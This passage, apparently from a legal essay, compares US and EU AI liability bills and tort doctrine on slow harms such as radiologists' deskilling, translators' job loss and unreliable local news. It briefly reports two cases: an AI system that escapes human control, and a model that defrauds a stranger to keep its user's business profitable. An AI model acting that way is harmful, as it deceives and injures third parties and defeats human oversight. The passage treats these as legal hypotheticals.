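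None of the three claimants' harms comes close to what the ARCH Act covers. The radiologist and the translator have suffered no physical injury, and unreliable news in one town does not debilitate a state. The bill also excludes models built and used for a single, well-defined task, so it would probably not apply to the radiologist's mammogram system even if that system had contributed to hundreds of deaths.

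*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which already carry strict liability. The bar for harm is high because a rule that severe needs a limit. If strict liability covered every financial loss, a developer would owe damages to each translator whose customers preferred the developer's product.

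An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses similar numbers for the opposite purpose, to limit AI developers' liability for "critical harms". These are killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, destroying property worth $1 billion or more, and using AI to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The limit would apply only if developers had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (April 2026). The families of 100 people killed in one disaster could lose their claims under the bill, but its narrow definition of harm helps victims of slow harm, such as the radiologist and the translator, who would keep whatever claims they already had.

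California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives victims no right to sue. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can seek penalties from those that do not. These duties concern "catastrophic risk". The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on safety plans and incident reports and does not let victims sue either.

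Neither law provides information to victims of slow harm, though neither takes anything away from them. Under SB 53, a developer that found its customers were losing skills would have no duty to report it, although it must report a catastrophic failure within days. Someone who later tried to show that the company had known about the problem would have no public filings to use as evidence.

The federal proposals on catastrophic risk also rely mainly on regulation. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes a draft in which the AI company Anthropic proposes that the government could block the release of a model that poses an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system that had escaped human control. Each of these conditions excludes gradual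 harm, the imminence requirement almost by definition.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill with a similar power to block releases. It would also give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a duty could in principle support negligence lawsuits. But the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz has said the talks are about biological and nuclear threats.

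In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Its main subjects are model safety and effects on the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so it is unusual in addressing labor displacement at all. But its duties for large frontier developers concern catastrophic risks. Those developers would have to publish and follow plans for such risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

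The U.S. Senate draft would also displace state AI laws, and the U.S. House draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. A state that had adopted the ARCH Act might then be unable to enforce it, because the bill imposes liability for developing and releasing models.

### What a 12-month window can catch

The ARCH Act's "cumulative operation" clause covers some diffuse harm, so it is a partial answer to critics who say liability proposals cover only sudden incidents. Suppose one developer's chatbots give bad medical advice to millions of people, and nine people a month die because of it. No single death would make the news, but after 12 months 108 people have died, and the developer is strictly liable for all of the deaths.

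The Act's threshold is in effect a limit on the rate of harm, because it applies to deaths within any 12 months. Eight deaths a month add up to 96 over that period, which is below the threshold. If that rate continued for ten years, 960 people would have died and none of their families would have a claim under the Act. The Act also counts deaths separately for each developer. If ten companies' models each caused 60 deaths in a year, 600 people would have died and nobody could use the Act.

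The wording is ambiguous about what must happen within the 12 months. In the institute's summary, the harm is measured over that period. In the bill, the phrase "over any twelve (12) month period" directly follows the words about operating the models, so a court could decide that only the operation must fit within a year and that the deaths may come later.

The difference would matter a great deal for harm with a long delay. Suppose a year of bad advice in 2027 leads to 150 deaths between 2028 and 2040, with never more than 20 in one year. The threshold is not met if the deaths must fall within 12 months, but it is met if only the operation must. Even under the second reading, the Act gives each claimant only six years from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. A family bereaved in 2028 would therefore have to sue by 2034, possibly before the hundredth death made the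 Act apply.

The limit is firmer for models that a developer releases for anyone to download and run. The developer is liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release. An illness that took a decade to appear would fall outside the Act on either reading.

The infrastructure category has no time window or numerical threshold. It may come closer than any other part of the bill to covering skill erosion, because it refers to a "model or asset". Read literally, these words include an AI model that a state has come to depend on. If staff at a state's hospitals had become less skilled at working without an AI model and the model then failed, the disruption could well have a debilitating effect on public health. The lawsuit would still be over the failure, but the failure would be severe enough to count because of the years of erosion. Erosion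 that never led to such a failure would not be covered.

The ARCH Act can reach harms that build up over time, so the criticism that these proposals cover only acute incidents is too broad about timing. It is more accurate about types of loss, because lost skills and jobs are not deaths, illnesses or property damage, however many accumulate.

### The AI LEAD Act

The widest definition of harm is in U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill has no threshold, and its definition begins with the usual property damage, physical injury, illness and death. It then adds:

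- "financial or reputational injury"
- emotional distress and mental anguish, and also "distortion of a person's behavior" if this would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person"
- other losses that derive from any of these.

Financial injury is a large addition because it appears to include pure economic loss. The harm must result from the "use" of an AI system, but the victim does not have to be the user. The bill defines AI systems broadly enough to include fairly ordinary statistical software.

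The phrase about distorted behavior sounds as if it could cover a good deal of epistemic degradation and perhaps some skill erosion. The qualification that follows it is demanding, though. American courts use the same words, "highly offensive to a reasonable person", for certain invasions of privacy, such as spying on someone at home. A chatbot that cultivates a lonely teenager's dependence on it might meet that standard. A slow drift toward checking fewer facts probably would not, because few people find it offensive, and many would call it convenient. (It is also unclear whether the qualification applies to anguish and distress or only to distorted behavior.)

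A claimant whose harm fits the definition must also prove one of four things: that the developer designed the product carelessly, that it carelessly failed to give adequate warnings, that the product did not match an express promise, or that the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when sold. Only the last is a strict liability claim. Claimants who rely on careless design must ordinarily show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk.

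The radiologist has a plausible case. Her lost salary is a financial injury, although the lost skill is not on the list. If she had kept her job but become a worse radiologist, she would have little to sue for. She could propose, as an alternative design, a setting that hides the AI's marks on every tenth scan until the doctor has recorded her own opinion, which would keep her skills in use. She could also say that nobody warned her, but the developer must have known of the risk, or reasonably should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. The Polish colonoscopy study appeared in 2025, so a company that sold its system in 2021 could point out that there was hardly any direct evidence of deskilling at the time, but a company selling the same system today could not.

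The developer might also argue that the risk was obvious. Under the bill, developers have no duty to warn of a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user, and a court might decide that any professional knows unpracticed skills fade. For users under 18, the presumption is that a risk is not obvious, which would help a student who never learned to write because a chatbot wrote her essays. She would still have to show a loss that the bill covers, such as lower earnings, which might not appear until she was 25.

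The translator's loss fits the definition more clearly, but her case is much weaker. She lost her income because the agency used an AI system, which is a financial injury on any ordinary reading. But the system worked as its developer designed it to. A translation model is defective if it translates badly, and the agency would have kept her if this one had. Any alternative design that was safer for her would be worse at translating, and a warning would have changed nothing. Suing the agency would not help either, because the bill makes businesses that deploy an AI system liable mainly when they substantially modify it, intentionally misuse it, or stand in for a developer that cannot pay. A business is not liable just for licensing and using one.

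The bill may not let the town itself sue. It defines "person" to include any government entity, and a claimant as any person who brings an action, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Towns are not on that list, and neither are companies, although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The state attorney general could sue and ask for an injunction, or the residents could bring a class action. They would then have to show a listed harm, and being unsure what to believe is not one. According to the bill's findings, its rules are also meant to work "without implicating expressive speech", which a publisher of AI-written news would quote in its defense.

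One rule that helps claimants appears to assume a sudden event. A court may infer a defect from circumstantial evidence when "the incident that harmed the claimant" is of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes. A court could easily draw this inference if a self-driving car swerved into a wall. The radiologist's attention declined over six years without any such incident, so the radiologist would have to prove the defect directly.

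The bill's time limit is generous by comparison. Claimants have four years to sue from when they discovered, or with reasonable care should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the period does not start until they come of age. The bill has no long-stop, an outer limit that ends the right to sue even if the injury is still undiscovered. It would also apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it. Its timing rules suit slow harm better than those of the other American texts.

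### Other bills on general harm

Tsalidis wrote a second model bill for the institute, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would declare frontier AI models to be products and their developers manufacturers, settling a question that has troubled courts. The bill does not define harm or set a time limit, so all three claimants would depend on each state's existing product liability law for both. Distributors and deployers could be liable along with the developer if the model was defective and their own conduct helped cause the harm.

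The bill uses potential harm to decide which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one that could cause death, substantial physical injury or illness, severe psychological harm or significant infrastructure disruption if it ran without meaningful human control. Once a model meets that threshold, victims of smaller harms can also sue. The mammogram system would again fall outside the bill because it is a single-task tool.

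The factors for deciding whether a model is defective have more to do with sudden harm than with slow harm. A court would consider whether a person could have understood and overridden the model's operations in time to prevent the harm, whether the developer had tested for dangerous capabilities, and whether it had guarded against misuse. The radiologist could have overruled the AI on any scan, but each time she had good reason not to.

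Developers would have to keep records of testing, monitoring and incidents for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer could not produce records it should have kept, the court could assume they were unfavorable to the developer. This would help people who have no access to the company's files. But the radiologist used her system for six years before she noticed anything. By then, the developer of a comparable frontier model could lawfully have deleted the records from the model's release.

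Trahan released a discussion draft of her own, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm that AI agents cause. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make suing developers easier for third parties, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The translator is a third party, and an agent may well be doing her old work, but it was her employer who decided to lay her off. The word "misconduct" in the title suggests an agent that does something wrong, such as deleting a stranger's files, rather than one that does a job competently.

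Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework on the same day, addressing "catastrophic" risks. Even within one party, lawmakers have not settled on which harms to target.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a narrower bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The bill responds to a gap in existing law. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, as Stanciuc explains, and intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. The "acute only" charge is accurate for this bill, but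 it is a weak criticism, because a hacking law would not be expected to cover slow harms such as those to translators.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from March 2026, is much broader. It would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, which sees the bill as a move toward product liability (*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*, 2026). It would not be hard to show that labor displacement was foreseeable, because AI executives have publicly predicted it for years. But tort law has never treated every foreseeable loss as grounds for a lawsuit. A bakery that opens across the street from another can foresee that its rival will lose customers, but it isn't liable for that loss. Unless Congress wrote job loss into the definition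 of harm, courts would probably apply the usual limits.

The RISE Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would reduce what some victims can claim. Under certain conditions, it would give developers immunity for errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a radiologist, uses AI in providing professional services. The immunity would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation. If deskilling led a radiologist to miss a tumor while using the AI, her patient might have to sue her or the hospital instead of the developer. The developer would then have less reason to prevent its product from weakening radiologists' skills. It is less clear whether the immunity would also block the radiologist's own claim, because she would be suing over the loss of her ability and not over an error in a particular case.

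### Europe's rules on defective products

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the new rules into effect. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market after that date. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that software and AI count as products under the rules, with strict liability if they are defective.

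Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death and personal injury, expressly including medically recognized damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, other than property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Its preamble rules out liability for pure economic loss. This definition of harm is wider than the ARCH Act's, because it has no threshold and includes psychiatric illness, but considerably narrower than the AI LEAD Act's.

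The radiologist would have no claim for her lost skill or salary. If she developed depression and a doctor diagnosed it, that would be a recognized injury, and she could claim for it if she showed that a defect in the AI system had caused it. The translator could become just as ill but would have no defect to base a claim on. The town could not claim because it is not an individual, and its residents have no injury that a doctor could diagnose.

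Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, although a substantial modification starts a new period. For personal injuries that are slow to appear, this second limit is 25 years. European lawmakers thus explicitly provided for slow harm, but with bodily disease in mind. The extension helps someone whose drug or insulation causes an illness after 20 years, but not someone who loses private data.

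The European Commission had proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Which losses count would still have depended on each country's law, so the directive could have helped a claimant like the radiologist in a country that compensates some economic losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

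### The texts compared

The table lists the main terms of the texts that deal with liability and of California's law. A dash marks terms that the available summaries of a draft do not specify.

| Text | Harm covered | Threshold | Who is liable | Standard | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill, July 2026) | Death, physical injury or illness, infrastructure disruption, property damage | 100 deaths, 500 injuries or over $1 billion, with accumulation over 12 months; no number for infrastructure | Frontier developers | Strict | 6 years from discovery of the injury |
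| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | Death, serious injury, property damage, weapons development | 100 people or $1 billion; none for weapons | Developers outside the shield | Shield requires no intent or recklessness, and published reports | – |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Death, serious injury, property damage | More than 50 people or over $1 billion, from a single incident | Frontier developers, to the state only | Breach of disclosure and reporting duties | No claim for victims |
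| AI LEAD Act (introduced September 2025) | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm; offensive distortion of behavior | None | Developers; deployers in some cases | Carelessness, broken promise or defect | 4 years from discovery of harm and cause |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | Whatever state product liability law covers | None for the harm; the model must be capable of serious harm | Developers, distributors, deployers | Defect | State law |
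| CLAIM Act (discussion draft, October 2026) | Harm that AI agents cause | – | Developers | Liable despite reasonable care | – |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (introduced October 2026) | Hacking | – | Developers and operators | For developers, failure to set reasonable limits | – |
| Trump America AI Act (discussion draft, March 2026) | Foreseeable harm | – | Developers and deployers | Duty of care | – |
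| EU Product Liability Directive (from December 9, 2026) | Physical and psychiatric injury, private property and data | None | Manufacturers and some others in the supply chain | Defect | 3 years from discovery; long-stop of 10 years, or 25 for latent injury |

Among the laws and bills whose full terms are known, those that define harm widely tend to set a demanding standard for liability. The AI LEAD Act covers a lost salary but requires carelessness, a broken promise or a defect. The ARCH Act requires no defect and covers only disasters. Drafters probably limited the harm or raised the standard because strict liability without a defect for every financial loss would make developers pay for ordinary competition. Neither act would compensate the translator, because her loss is too small for the ARCH Act and involves nothing defective under the AI LEAD Act.

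The time limits start from different events, so they differ more than the number of years suggests. Suppose the radiologist's AI system went on sale in January 2027, she failed her test in 2033, and she first had reason to connect the failure with the AI in 2040, when better research appeared. Under the AI LEAD Act, her four years would begin in 2040. Under the ARCH Act, her time would have run out in 2039, because its limit runs from discovery of the injury and the rule does not mention the cause. In Europe, the ten-year long-stop would have ended her claim in 2037, unless a substantial modification had restarted it or a court accepted that she had a latent personal injury.

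## Which losses the law treats as injury

A claimant whose loss no AI statute covers can still sue under general tort law, but she may lose before the court examines what the AI did. American defendants can ask a judge to rule that the claimant has no legal remedy even if every fact she alleges is true. Claims over lost jobs, lost skills and unreliable information are vulnerable at this stage. Judges have defended some of the obstacles at length, but others are by-products of rules that courts made for physical injuries such as broken bones and lung disease.

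### Lost jobs and pure economic loss

In October 2015 an underground gas store near Los Angeles began a leak that lasted four months. About 15,000 people moved out, and local businesses lost customers. Enrollment at a martial arts school collapsed, and a building contractor's business fell by a quarter. The businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court assumed that the company had been careless and that the leak had cost the businesses money. It still ruled unanimously for the company, because none of the businesses claimed personal injury or property damage.

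The businesses had suffered pure economic loss, and American companies have no general duty to take care to avoid causing it. Courts apply the same rule to lost wages. The California judges cite cases from Washington, D.C., and Connecticut in which a flood and an explosion closed workplaces and the employees recovered nothing for lost pay. The translator whose agency replaced her with software doesn't even have an accident to point to as the cause of her loss.

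The court's main difficulty was deciding where liability should stop. The businesses wanted to include everyone trading within five miles of the leak. The judges saw no good reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, a supplier ten miles away, or an employee whose hours the shop had cut. Physical damage is usually confined to a limited area, but one firm's lost income becomes a loss for its suppliers, then for their staff. The judges also discussed insurance. A business knows roughly what it earns and can insure that sum, whereas an insurer could hardly price a policy that covered a gas company for the lost income of a whole district. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court caps gas company’s liability for Aliso Canyon leak* (2019) reports that the court admitted its rule was only the "least-worst" available.

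The insurance argument is weaker for job loss. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) makes a version of it for AI, arguing that strict liability would duplicate the health and other insurance that victims already have, and that the public would pay for both through higher prices. But few people have insurance against the decline of their occupation beyond some months of unemployment benefit, so liability for job loss would duplicate little.

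Courts make exceptions. In California a claimant can recover if she was the intended beneficiary of a transaction that the defendant mishandled, such as the heir under a will that a notary drew up badly. This doesn't help the translator, since the agency bought the software to stop paying her. New Jersey allows more claims. In 1985 its supreme court let an airline sue a railroad after a fire shut an airport terminal for twelve hours, because the airline belonged to a small class of businesses that the railroad could have identified in advance. Almost all other American courts have declined to follow this ruling. According to Stapleton (2002), common-law courts outside the United States have rejected a fixed rule and ask case by case whether the defendant was pursuing a "legitimate" economic interest.

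### Losing to a lawful competitor

The translator might do well under the New Jersey test, because a company that sells translation software to an agency can predict which people will lose work, and roughly how many. She would still lose her case because of a separate and much older principle that lawful competition is not a wrong. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced down their fees. The English court rejected their claim because the rival had not wronged them, even though they had lost money.

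The principle also applies outside business rivalry. *Why pure economic loss is generally not recoverable in negligence* gives the example of a footballer whose goal loses money for everyone who bet against his team. People constantly impose losses like this on one another, and a duty to avoid doing so would leave everyone free to do very little.

The developer meant to replace people like the translator, but that doesn't help her claim either. *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss* (Parisi, Palmer and Bussani, 2005) surveyed European legal systems and found that all of them allow recovery for intentionally inflicted financial loss. But competitors always intend to take customers from each other, so courts look for something more, such as fraud, threats or a broken contract. If the developer had lied to the agency about the quality of her work, she might well have a case.

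Even proposals to extend liability for AI keep this limit. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's business profitable. If a human employee did this, the victim could sue for deceit. But the developer has only been careless, and a stranger usually can't sue over carelessness that costs them money, so the victim may get nothing from the developer. The article calls such gaps "remedial black holes" and proposes that courts fill them by extending the developer's duty of care to cases where a model behaves much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. This reform would not help the translator, because a human who translated faster and charged less would have done nothing wrong either.

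### Whether liability ought to reach job loss

The economic defense of the present rule rests on the difference between a private loss and a loss to society. A factory fire leaves society with one less factory, but when customers move from one shop to another, the first shop's loss is largely the second shop's gain. Parisi and his co-authors argue that tort law should compensate financial loss only to the extent that society as a whole is worse off.

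Suppose the agency paid its translator $50,000 a year, the software costs $5,000 a year, and the best other job she can find pays $35,000. She loses $15,000 a year and the agency saves $45,000, so together they are $30,000 better off. On this view, a court that made someone pay for her loss would penalize a change that does more good than harm.

The defense leaves out who gains and who loses. In the same example, if the agency has 3,000 customers and passes the whole saving on to them, each gains $15 a year while one person loses $15,000. The total goes up, but none of the gain goes to her. If she finds no other work, she loses $50,000 against a saving of $45,000, which is a net loss. Employers may not take this into account, because a firm that automates keeps the saving, while the drop in its former workers' spending mostly hurts other firms.

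Damages also wouldn't necessarily deter useful change, because damages of the right size would compensate the translator without stopping it. If every developer owed her $15,000, each could charge $20,000 for its software instead of $5,000, and the agency would still save money by switching.

Courts would rarely set damages at the right amount. They would have to work out what each claimant would have earned without the software, then decide whether her landlord and a café she frequented could sue as well. Lawyers' fees would consume much of the money, and a developer that gives its model away has no price it could raise to cover the damages. These are good reasons to keep job loss out of the courts, but the people who lose out could still be helped in other ways. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI safety work should prioritize the future of work, recommends support for displaced workers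 and royalties for creative workers whose material developers use in training. The royalties would rest on a different complaint, that the developer took something from the worker.

Some comparative lawyers think the rule on pure economic loss is a historical accident, and several of the usual arguments for it are poor. Anyone can foresee that closing a motorway will cost truckers money, which weakens the argument that financial losses are hard to foresee. Courts also readily award lost earnings to someone with a broken leg, which is hard to square with the argument that people matter more than property and property more than money. Parisi and colleagues point out that France and Belgium presume that financial loss is recoverable, with no sign that this has made it harder to recover for injury or property damage. The rule does look accidental when applied to Ramakrishnan's fraud victim, but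 not when applied to the translator. The principle of lawful competition would exclude her claim even if courts abolished the rule, and courts have deliberately defended that exclusion for six centuries.

### Deafness, scarred lungs and lost skills

A professional who has lost a skill is in a different position, because she has lost something of her own. Tort law has a close precedent in industrial deafness. Noise can take up to 15 years to do permanent damage, according to *General Observations*, a medical and legal account of the condition. The damage is painless, many workers do not notice it until ordinary age-related hearing loss adds to it, and often they lose no wages. It stops getting worse when the noise stops. English courts nevertheless accept it as an injury, even in mild cases. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011, the trial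 judge had valued a knitting worker's slight hearing loss, with a small contribution to her tinnitus, at £5,000.

In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co* (2007), by contrast, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused compensation to workers with pleural plaques, which are patches of thickened tissue around the lungs caused by asbestos fibers. Doctors rarely detect plaques in the first 20 years after exposure, according to Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that damage means being "worse off", and that a change in the body with no effect on health or capability leaves a person no worse off. The workers also argued that the plaques, their anxiety and their risk of future disease together amounted to an injury. The Lords accepted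 the employers' reply, recounted in the New Law Journal, that three things that are not injuries on their own do not become one when combined.

The law professor Robert Stevens, quoted in Oliphant's *Johnston v NEI* (2007), thought the result "wholly unsurprising". The Law Gazette's *Issue of principle* reports that a judge in the court below had dissented, writing that justice to the injured men should outweigh the policy arguments against them. Scotland reversed the ruling by statute in 2009 and Northern Ireland in 2011. England and Wales kept it, but the government offered £5,000 to people who had already begun claims, according to the *Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) Act (Northern Ireland) 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011). Lawmakers can therefore treat a harmless change as a compensable injury.

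A deskilled radiologist has something in common with the men in *Rothwell* for as long as her AI system works, since she feels nothing and her patients get the same results. But the men's plaques would never have mattered, and her lost skill matters as soon as the system is unavailable. A better comparison is *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), which concerned steelworkers whose lungs silica dust had scarred. They noticed nothing in ordinary life, but the damage would have shown under unusual exertion or during another illness, and the House of Lords held that this was enough. (It did the men no good, because their time to sue had run out before they knew they were ill.)

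The most useful case for a claimant is the UK Supreme Court's *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018). Three factory workers had become sensitive to platinum salts because their employer had not cleaned its factories properly. They had no symptoms and would have none unless they were exposed to the salts again, which happens only in certain workplaces. The employer removed them from that work, and two lost their jobs. The lower courts treated their loss as pure economic loss. The Supreme Court held instead that the men had lost part of their "bodily capacity for work" and that this was a personal injury.

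Lady Black, who wrote the judgment, tested the idea with the example of a coffee taster whose sense of taste is slightly dulled by someone's negligence. Nobody else would notice the change, but he could no longer do his job, and she thought a court would readily call that an injury. Another taster might have a healthy tongue but lose the ability to tell a good bean from a mediocre one after six years of approving a machine's scores. The damage to his working life would be the same, but Lady Black's reasoning depends on the bodily change in her example.

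| Condition | Change in the body | Loss of function | Injury in English law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial deafness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lungs scarred by silica (*Cartledge*) | Yes | Under unusual exertion | Yes |
| Pleural plaques (*Rothwell*) | Yes | No | No |
| Sensitivity to platinum salts (*Dryden*) | Yes | For one type of work | Yes |
| Lost professional skill | Hard to demonstrate | When working without AI | Unsettled |

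Like the deaf worker, the deskilled professional has lost an ability, but she lost hers through disuse. A lawyer could argue that forgetting a skill changes the brain, but so does any other forgetting. A more promising argument would rely on some British statutes that define personal injury to include any impairment of a person's "physical or mental condition". Regaining the skill with practice would not defeat her claim, just as a broken leg is still an injury if it heals, but it would reduce the damages. If the Norwegian colonoscopy researchers are right that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, she might be awarded only the cost of retraining and a few months' pay.

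Students who sued over skills they never acquired have had mixed results. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords held a local authority liable because its psychologist had failed to notice a pupil's dyslexia, and accepted that her lower attainment and earnings counted as damage. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a California court rejected a claim by a student who said he had left high school reading at the level of a ten-year-old. The court found that the schools owed him no duty of care.

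Where the law excludes lost skills, it does so mostly by accident. Courts defined injury in cases about dust, noise and machinery, in which a lost ability always came with a damaged body, so they had no need to consider the two separately. They could still find reasons to exclude lost skills. Skills fade whenever people stop using them, and a court that compensated radiologists for this would soon face similar claims from drivers who can no longer read a map.

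### Consent and the employer's role

Deafness was an injury long before employers had to pay for it. People had known for more than a century that loud noise causes deafness but regarded it as part of the job. The British government first advised employers to protect workers in 1963, and Ashworth (1972), in *Berry v. Stone Manganese Marine Ltd*, gave one of the first English judgments against an employer for deafness. *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) concerned shipyard workers, some of whom had been exposed to noise as far back as the 1930s (legalguide.ie). The judge explained the delay in liability by saying that an employer is not negligent for accepting a risk that its whole industry regards as inescapable, but must keep up as knowledge improves.

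The knitting worker in *Baker* lost even though her factory was loud enough to damage her hearing. The noise was below the limit in the official code of practice, and the UK Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that an ordinary employer could rely on the code. The trial judge had treated two larger companies more severely because they understood the risk earlier. A hospital that adopts AI today is probably in the position of an ordinary employer in the early 1960s. If it had tested its doctors and found that their unaided performance had fallen, it would be in a worse legal position than a hospital that had never tested them. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability likewise discourages AI developers from investigating risks that nobody else is well placed to find.

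Consent matters more for lost skills than for lost hearing, because people often choose to use AI. A freelance designer who uses AI for her sketching resembles someone who goes to loud concerts. An employee whose hospital requires an AI system has much less choice, and since 1891 English courts have refused to treat staying in a job as agreement to its dangers. Offering employees protection may not be enough. The complaint in *Berry* was partly that the employer had done nothing to encourage workers to wear ear protection. A hospital could face a similar complaint if it offered practice sessions without AI but scheduled them for Sunday evenings.

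Developers may try to limit their liability for these losses through their terms of service. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would make such terms unenforceable if they waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability. In the United States, workers' compensation usually replaces lawsuits by employees against their employers. In Britain an employee can sue, but the lower courts in *Dryden* held that an employer has a duty to protect its staff from injury, not from financial loss, so she would again have to show that her lost skill is an injury.

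### Claims for risk and for medical monitoring

Some American courts allow people to recover money before the harm is complete. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), residents had drunk well water contaminated by a town's landfill. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to compensate them for their increased risk of disease, because nobody could say how large it was, but it made the town pay for regular medical checks. The court reasoned that a careful person in their position would now need the checks, and that the town had created the need.

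Courts disagree about whether people exposed to a hazard can recover the cost of medical monitoring before they become ill. In 1997, in a case under the federal law on railroad injuries, the U.S. Supreme Court refused a lump sum for checkups to a railroad pipefitter who had been heavily exposed to asbestos dust but was not ill. In 2009, Massachusetts recognized a claim by healthy long-term smokers for lung scans. New York's highest court refused an almost identical claim against the same cigarette company in 2013, worried that people with no disease would use up money that sick claimants needed. In England, since *Rothwell*, risk alone does not count as damage.

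In principle, monitoring suits skill erosion better than many diseases. A hospital could have each radiologist read 50 old scans without AI every six months. The test would be cheap and would catch the decline early, and practice might reverse it, whereas the outlook for lung cancer found on a scan is often much worse. Courts would also not have to decide what a lost skill is worth. But they designed monitoring claims for people exposed to toxic substances and at risk of serious disease, and many require proof of both. Courts in a state that does not treat a lost skill as an injury are unlikely to order a company to pay for detecting one.

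Monitoring has nothing to offer the translator, who knows exactly what she has lost.

### Shared knowledge and standing to sue

Unreliable public information raises a problem that the other two harms do not, which is to find someone entitled to bring the case. In American federal courts a claimant needs standing: she must have suffered a concrete injury that affects her personally, that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. State courts set their own rules, and some are looser. The concern is old. In the gas leak case the California Supreme Court quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it "unreasonable to multiply suits" by letting every member of the public sue over a harm that all of them share. (Officials can sometimes sue on the public's behalf, for example over a public nuisance.)

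*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how strictly federal courts define injury from false information. A credit reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other suspects. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages because the company had sent their reports to lenders and other businesses. The rest had the same false statement in their files, but the court held that it had not harmed them because nobody outside the company had seen it. Since even a false label in a person's own file may not count as an injury, courts are very unlikely to treat a general decline in the quality of local news as one.

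A widely shared harm can still count as an injury if it is concrete. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court let a group of voters sue the Federal Election Commission for failing to make an organization disclose its political spending. Millions of other voters lacked the same information, but a statute entitled all of them to it. Congress could probably do the same for AI, for instance by requiring developers to publish error rates and letting users sue to get them. A right to a well-informed public would be harder to create because nobody could say what would satisfy it.

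The limit on standing is deliberate. Judges argue that harms that fall on everyone are a matter for elected lawmakers, who can weigh them against other interests. But people who lose too little to sue also have little reason to press lawmakers to act.

### Free speech and false information

A claimant with standing would still have to deal with the First Amendment, which protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to treat all false speech as unprotected. Some laws do punish falsehood, such as those against fraud and defamation, but they protect identifiable victims, and a false report that the council voted to close a library does not defame anyone.

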